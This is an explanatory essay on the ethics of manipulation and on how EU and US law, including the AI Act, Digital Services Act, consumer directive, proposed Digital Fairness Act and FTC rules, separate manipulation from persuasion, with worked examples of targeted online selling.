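Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, objects that Gibert chooses which rights to recognize to suit her cases. In one case, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who is short. Molly tells him truthfully that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says this wrongs Tom because he has a right not to be misled. Parmer replies that she cannot simply assume this right while denying a right not to be manipulated. He adds that people constantly complain of being manipulated, and that Gibert has to explain why they are all wrong about what they are complaining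 of.

The first objection is fair, but it may also apply to philosophers who claim a right not to be manipulated, since they too have to say what the right covers. If it prohibits what the saleswoman does, many ordinary sales techniques violate it.

In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen argues that manipulation is not inherently bad, because no feature that makes actions wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of it. He also calls manipulation a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand one another when rational persuasion would not work. For example, someone might use charm instead of argument to put a nervous guest at ease. In his 2025 book, he concludes that manipulation is not even typically bad.

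This conclusion depends heavily on Cohen's broad definition. If charming a nervous guest is manipulation, much manipulation is harmless. Most of it has little in common with a company secretly using customers' records to influence what they buy. Cohen could therefore be right about manipulation in general even if most online manipulation by companies is wrong. In Priya's case, he would ask whether the shop had exploited or disrespected her, and would not hold the manipulation alone against it.

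Marcia Baron takes a position between Cohen's and the view that manipulation is always wrong to some degree. She holds that there is a presumption against manipulation that sometimes doesn't apply. For example, a footballer who tricks an opponent with a feint has done nothing wrong. In other cases the presumption applies but something else outweighs it, as when an interrogator manipulates a prisoner into revealing where he has hidden a bomb. Because the presumption still applies, the interrogator should have asked a straightforward question if the prisoner would have answered it, whereas the footballer had no such reason to avoid the feint.

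What the shop should do about Priya's page depends on which of these philosophers is right. If only harm matters, it could keep arranging pages this way as long as it checked that customers were happy with their purchases and could afford them. If the wrong is to her autonomy, the shop would have to tell her why she is seeing the expensive chairs first, or stop putting them first for that reason. If Gibert is right, the shop would need to find out whether it had infringed any of Priya's rights, and could leave the page alone if it had not.

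### Votes and purchases

Susser and colleagues think that hidden influence on votes is worse than hidden influence on purchases. Shops respond to what people buy, but democratic institutions are supposed to reflect decisions that citizens have reached autonomously. A campaign that secretly sways enough voters therefore damages the public's ability to govern itself as well as the voters' own autonomy. The problem is worse because only a few companies control the tools. They note that Americans generally protect consumer decisions less than political ones, but they do not think advertisers may therefore influence people however they like.

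For an individual, a purchase can matter more than a vote, because one vote almost never decides an election, while a secretly steered loan can ruin the borrower. The argument that hidden influence is worse in politics than in commerce is stronger when applied to an election as a whole. Priya can return her chair, and nobody else has to use it, but voters cannot remove a government a week after electing it, and it also governs the people who voted against it. There is little evidence that hidden influence has changed the result of an election, so for now this is mostly an argument about risk.

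It also assumes a fairly demanding view of democracy. On that view, an election gives a government authority because it expresses the citizens' own judgement, so hidden influence weakens that authority even when the better candidate wins. But some people value elections mainly as a peaceful way to remove bad governments. For them, hidden influence matters less as long as voters can still do that, though it would matter a great deal if a government used it to stay in power.

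Suppose two parties use the same hidden techniques and move equal numbers of voters in opposite directions. The election result is the same as if neither had used them. By the autonomy argument, both parties wronged the voters they influenced. Whether they also damaged collective self-government depends on whether democracy requires only the right result or also requires voters to reach it in the right way.

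People who apply this argument to real elections may see manipulation wherever others vote in ways they dislike. Sarah Skwire made a similar criticism of *Phishing for Phools*, a book about manipulative selling by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller. She accused them of contempt for poorer people's decisions, because they treated choices that seemed irrational to them as signs of manipulation. A losing party can easily make the same mistake about its opponent's voters. Susser and colleagues help guard against this mistake by judging a campaign on whether it tried to hide its influence, not on whether people voted sensibly.

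## How the law separates manipulation from persuasion

The furniture shop that secretly used £900 chairs to influence Priya may have wronged her without breaking any law. None of the main EU or US rules bans influence just because it is hidden. Each rule has its own conditions, which may include concealment, an exploited vulnerability, targeting, intention, an effect on the decision, or harm. Conduct that meets the 2019 definition of manipulation can easily fall outside a rule because it lacks one of that rule's conditions.

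### The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A system is banned only if it meets all these conditions, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator.

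Susser and colleagues think that a person can be manipulated into doing what she would have done anyway, so the Act is narrower than their account in this respect, though broader in others. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (2025) say that nobody has to intend the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully" in the Act. The ban can apply to a system that picked up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learned them because they earned high ratings from users, unless the behaviour is merely incidental and the provider took appropriate precautions. This is close to the view that careless designers are responsible for what their software learns.

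The European Commission's guidelines also cover techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist, so the influence does not always have to be hidden. A chatbot that openly tempted a recovering alcoholic to drink could therefore break the law, although on the 2019 account Adams did not manipulate Wilson by doing the same. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which may read the Act differently.

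The condition of significant harm, which can be physical, psychological or financial, excludes most cases. One of the Commission's examples of such harm is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may drive some to suicide. By contrast, it sees no significant harm in a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking. Susser and colleagues would call the chatbot manipulative if its makers hid those techniques from users, and would then ask whether the benefit justified the manipulation, a question that does not arise under the ban.

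National authorities enforce the ban and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission concludes that authorities should interpret the ban narrowly because the penalties are severe.

### What counts as lawful persuasion

The European Commission separates manipulation from persuasion much as the 2019 account does. Manipulation is mostly covert and leads people to decisions they might not make if they were fully aware of the influence, while persuasion is transparent and leaves people able to judge for themselves. The Commission also considers consent, so a language app may use subliminal techniques to speed up learning if its users know about them and freely agree, just as Scanlon could let a decorator choose his furniture.

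The Commission then adds that persuasion aligns the interests of both parties, which is too strict. A car dealer who openly makes the best case for an expensive model is persuading the buyer, even if she doesn't have his interests at heart. The Commission also expects persuasion to include an explanation of the AI system's objectives and how it works, which is more than the rough understanding that Susser and colleagues ask for. This strictness does little harm in practice, because an influence that falls short of the description is still legal unless it meets every condition of the ban.

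Ordinary advertising has some extra protection. According to *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, common commercial practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Whether an advertisement complies depends largely on data protection and consumer law.

### The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban again requires a material distortion of behaviour and actual or likely significant harm, but the influence can be entirely open. No one has to show that the influence impaired an informed decision, because the European Commission assumes that people in these groups are already less able to protect themselves.

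The Commission gives the example of software that targets advertisements for predatory loans at people in poor postcodes who are in serious financial trouble. Temporary unemployment and heavy debt can count as a social or economic situation. Loneliness cannot, because anyone may experience it, but exploiting it might still break the ban on manipulative techniques. This list is much shorter than the one in Susser and colleagues' account, where a private fear or a bad night can be a vulnerability.

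When the European Union amended the AI Act in 2026, it added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images of identifiable people. It did not change the wording of the two bans on manipulation and exploitation.

### Interfaces and advertising to minors

The Digital Services Act covers online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces. Under Article 25, a platform may not design its interface in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. No one has to prove intention or harm. But as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, Article 25 leaves out practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers. It also does not apply to a company that only sells its own services online, like the one that stores Dana's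 invoices.

The Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because users could buy the blue tick that had once marked verified accounts, which made it harder to judge which accounts were genuine. That case concerned deception, so we can infer little from it about how the Commission would treat a hidden influence that misled nobody.

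The rules on advertising are simpler because an investigator doesn't have to decide whether an advertisement was manipulative. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about a person. Platforms may not use it to show advertisements to users they are reasonably certain are minors, and they may not use profiling based on sensitive data, such as health or political opinions, to advertise to anyone. The drawback is that the rule for minors also forbids using a fifteen-year-old's reading about football to show her advertisements for football boots.

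### Misleading and aggressive practices

The EU's main consumer law on this subject, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, applies to every trader, online or offline. It has separate tests for misleading and aggressive practices.

A practice is misleading if it gives consumers false information, deceives them even with accurate statements, or leaves out important information they need. It must also be likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision she would not otherwise have made. The company's false warning that it would delete Dana's invoices would count as misleading.

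A practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence and is likely to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to pressure the consumer. Authorities must consider, among other things, whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

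These tests work well for deception and coercion but less well for manipulation without deception, such as the true but irrelevant reminder about tax inspections that stopped Dana cancelling. An authority could argue that the company's knowledge of her anxiety gave it power over her, or rely on the directive's general ban on practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to distort consumers' behaviour.

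According to the European Commission, an authority has to show only that a practice was likely to affect the average consumer's decision, not that it did. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the average consumer can have cognitive biases, which makes it harder for a company to argue that a reasonable person would have seen through its design.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the directive and apply directly in every member state. It would keep the existing tests and add new rules for digital practices. As of early December, neither Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, had taken a position on the proposal. The rules would apply twelve months after the regulation comes into force.

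The proposal would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces from platforms to all traders. It would also ban ten dark patterns outright, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A regulator would then have to show only that a company had used one of these patterns, not that the pattern had affected consumers' decisions.

For features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endless scrolling, the main safeguard would be an off switch. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects that this leaves people to protect themselves from designs that companies have tested on them. The Commission considered turning such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. The cookie banner experiments support her objection, since one extra click stopped many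 people from refusing cookies. In *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) likewise argue that manipulative designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement.

The proposal would also change who counts as vulnerable. The present directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity, and the new text would add "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal points out that tiredness or loneliness alone can change how someone responds to commercial pressure, but few courts would regard a tiring day as a grave circumstance.

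### Dark patterns in American law

The United States has no general federal law against manipulation. The FTC relies mainly on a ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A disguised subscription can be deceptive, and charging people for something they never agreed to can be unfair.

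The FTC used these ideas against Amazon in 2023. It alleged that Amazon had signed millions of people up for its Prime subscription without their consent and made it hard to cancel. Amazon's staff had named the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem, and the FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options in it. The FTC also relied on a 2010 law that requires online subscription sellers to disclose the terms, get informed consent and provide a simple way to cancel.

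In September 2025 a judge ruled that Amazon had broken the 2010 law by taking people's billing details before disclosing the terms. Days later, during the trial, Amazon settled without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, and to offer a clear button for declining Prime. The case therefore ended without a verdict on whether the cancellation process was illegal. Much of that process was in plain view. The 2019 account does not treat such open obstruction as manipulation, but the 2010 law covers it by requiring simple cancellation.

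Some states come closer to the philosophers' language. California's privacy law defines a dark pattern as an interface with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice", and Colorado and Connecticut use almost the same words. In California, a company's intention is relevant but not decisive. Although broadly worded, these definitions belong to privacy laws and mostly determine whether someone has validly agreed to the use of her data, so California's law would not stop a carmaker from using a manipulative page to sell a car. In 2025 California's regulator fined Honda $632,500, partly because its website let people accept cookies in one step but required two to refuse them.

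### A right not to be manipulated

In his 2025 book on manipulation, Sunstein argues that people should have a right not to be manipulated. He regards the worst cases as a kind of theft, in which a company gets people's money without their real agreement. He would have the law begin by banning particular practices of this sort, rather than everything his definition of manipulation covers.

One reason for this caution is that a general ban on manipulation would be vague. A shop owner can find out whether her prices are accurate, but she may not know whether her window display respects her customers' ability to deliberate. If a court could fine her for guessing wrong, she might stop doing things that harm nobody. Lists of banned practices, like the ten in the EU proposal, avoid this problem, but companies can invent practices that aren't listed. That is presumably why the Commission wants the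 power to extend its list.

In the United States, free speech is also a serious obstacle. The government can ban misleading advertising fairly easily, but it needs a strong justification for restricting true advertising. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that limited the use of doctors' prescription records in marketing. Drug companies used the records to tailor their sales pitches to individual doctors. The Court held that a state may not restrict speech for being too persuasive. A legislature that wanted to ban secret targeting would therefore have to base the ban on the secrecy, not on how well the targeting works. It could more easily defend a duty to disclose the targeting, but experiments suggest that many disclosures have little effect.

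Proof may be the hardest problem for an individual. To show that the shop had manipulated her into spending more, Priya would have to learn that her page differed from other people's and show that she would otherwise have bought the £80 chair, and she can do neither. The shop, however, can compare sales from the two versions of the page, and a regulator could demand the results. This is a reason to have public authorities enforce a right against manipulation by investigating practices, which are also what Susser and colleagues judge, rather than to rely on customers' lawsuits.

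### The rules compared

The table shows what each rule requires, with the 2019 definition for comparison. For most of the rules, a likely effect on the decision is enough.

| Rule | Hiding | Vulnerability | Targeting | Intention | Effect on decision | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 account | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Act: manipulative techniques | Not always | No | No | No | Yes | Significant |
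| AI Act: vulnerabilities | No | Age, disability, social or economic situation | Usually | No | Yes | Significant |
| Digital Services Act: interfaces | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Digital Services Act: minors | No | Being under 18 | Profiling | No | No | No |
| EU directive: misleading | False impression or missing information | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| EU directive: aggressive | No | Relevant, not required | No | No | Yes | No |
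| FTC: deceptive | Misleading claim or omission | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| FTC: unfair | No | No | No | No | No | Substantial |
| California: dark patterns | No | No | No | Relevant, not required | Yes | No |

Intention is decisive only in the 2019 account. Legislators have good reason to leave intention out, because a company can hide its intentions or let software find the technique. But they also need a way to exclude harmless influences, and the rules differ most in how they do this. The AI Act uses a high threshold of harm, the consumer rules use the reactions of an average person, and the rule on minors uses age.

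### An advertisement timed to low mood

The shop in the earlier example sells heavy blankets for €90. Its software infers from a woman's late-night scrolling that she is probably unhappy. At one in the morning, a social network shows her an advertisement that begins "Feeling alone tonight?" and accurately describes the blanket. The shop hides from her why the advertisement appears at that hour.

The European Commission's guidelines describe a similar case, in which a system manipulates consumers by secretly inferring their emotions and offering them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. Such a system is illegal under the AI Act only if the harm is also significant. Selling someone a €90 blanket that works as described is very unlikely to cause significant harm. Selling a million of them would probably not change this, since the Commission says that the effects on each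 individual must be significant. If the shop sold high-interest loans in the same way, the harm could easily be significant. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities does not apply to the woman, because loneliness is not one of the vulnerabilities it lists.

The Digital Services Act bars the network from using her mood to choose her advertisements if her mood counts as health data, whether or not the advertisements harm her. A prediction that she has depression would almost certainly count. A prediction that she feels low tonight is less certain to count, though the Court of Justice has read "sensitive data" broadly enough to include some information that can only be inferred. The Act also requires the network to let users see the main reasons why they are shown an advertisement. This is the rule that most directly addresses hidden influence, and the network would probably break it by disclosing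 her age and location but not her mood. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that data protection law also requires companies to treat people's data fairly, so the profiling may be illegal even if the advertisement is not.

The consumer directive offers the best argument against the shop itself. The advertisement is misleading only if the average consumer needs to know the reason for its timing, and no rule clearly establishes that. It is less clear whether the advertisement is aggressive. In 2021 guidance, the Commission suggested that a trader's use of knowledge about a consumer's vulnerability could amount to undue influence, for example when the trader targets a teenager with emotional advertisements while the teenager is in a vulnerable mood. But a court would still have to find that the shop applied pressure and that this significantly impaired the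 woman's freedom of choice. The shop could reply that 97% of the unhappy people who saw the advertisement did not buy anything.

The Digital Fairness Act does not appear to settle the matter. In its 2025 consultation, the Commission mentioned targeted advertising that exploits "negative mental states", as Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025) reports. The Commission's impact assessment then favoured a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no such general ban in the Act's article on personalised advertising. That article covers only minors and sensitive data, so an adult's low mood would still raise the same question about health data.

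In the United States the shop would probably be safe. It has made no misleading claim. The FTC could argue that people cannot reasonably avoid an influence they don't know about, and it has long held that a small harm to many people can be a substantial injury. But it would have to explain how someone who paid a fair price for a good blanket was injured. California's law might invalidate the woman's consent to tracking if the company had obtained it with a dark pattern, but it would not forbid the advertisement.

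Suppose she is fifteen and the network knows it. The Digital Services Act forbids the advertisement because it relies on profiling, so nobody has to decide whether she was manipulated, how unhappy she was or whether she liked the blanket.
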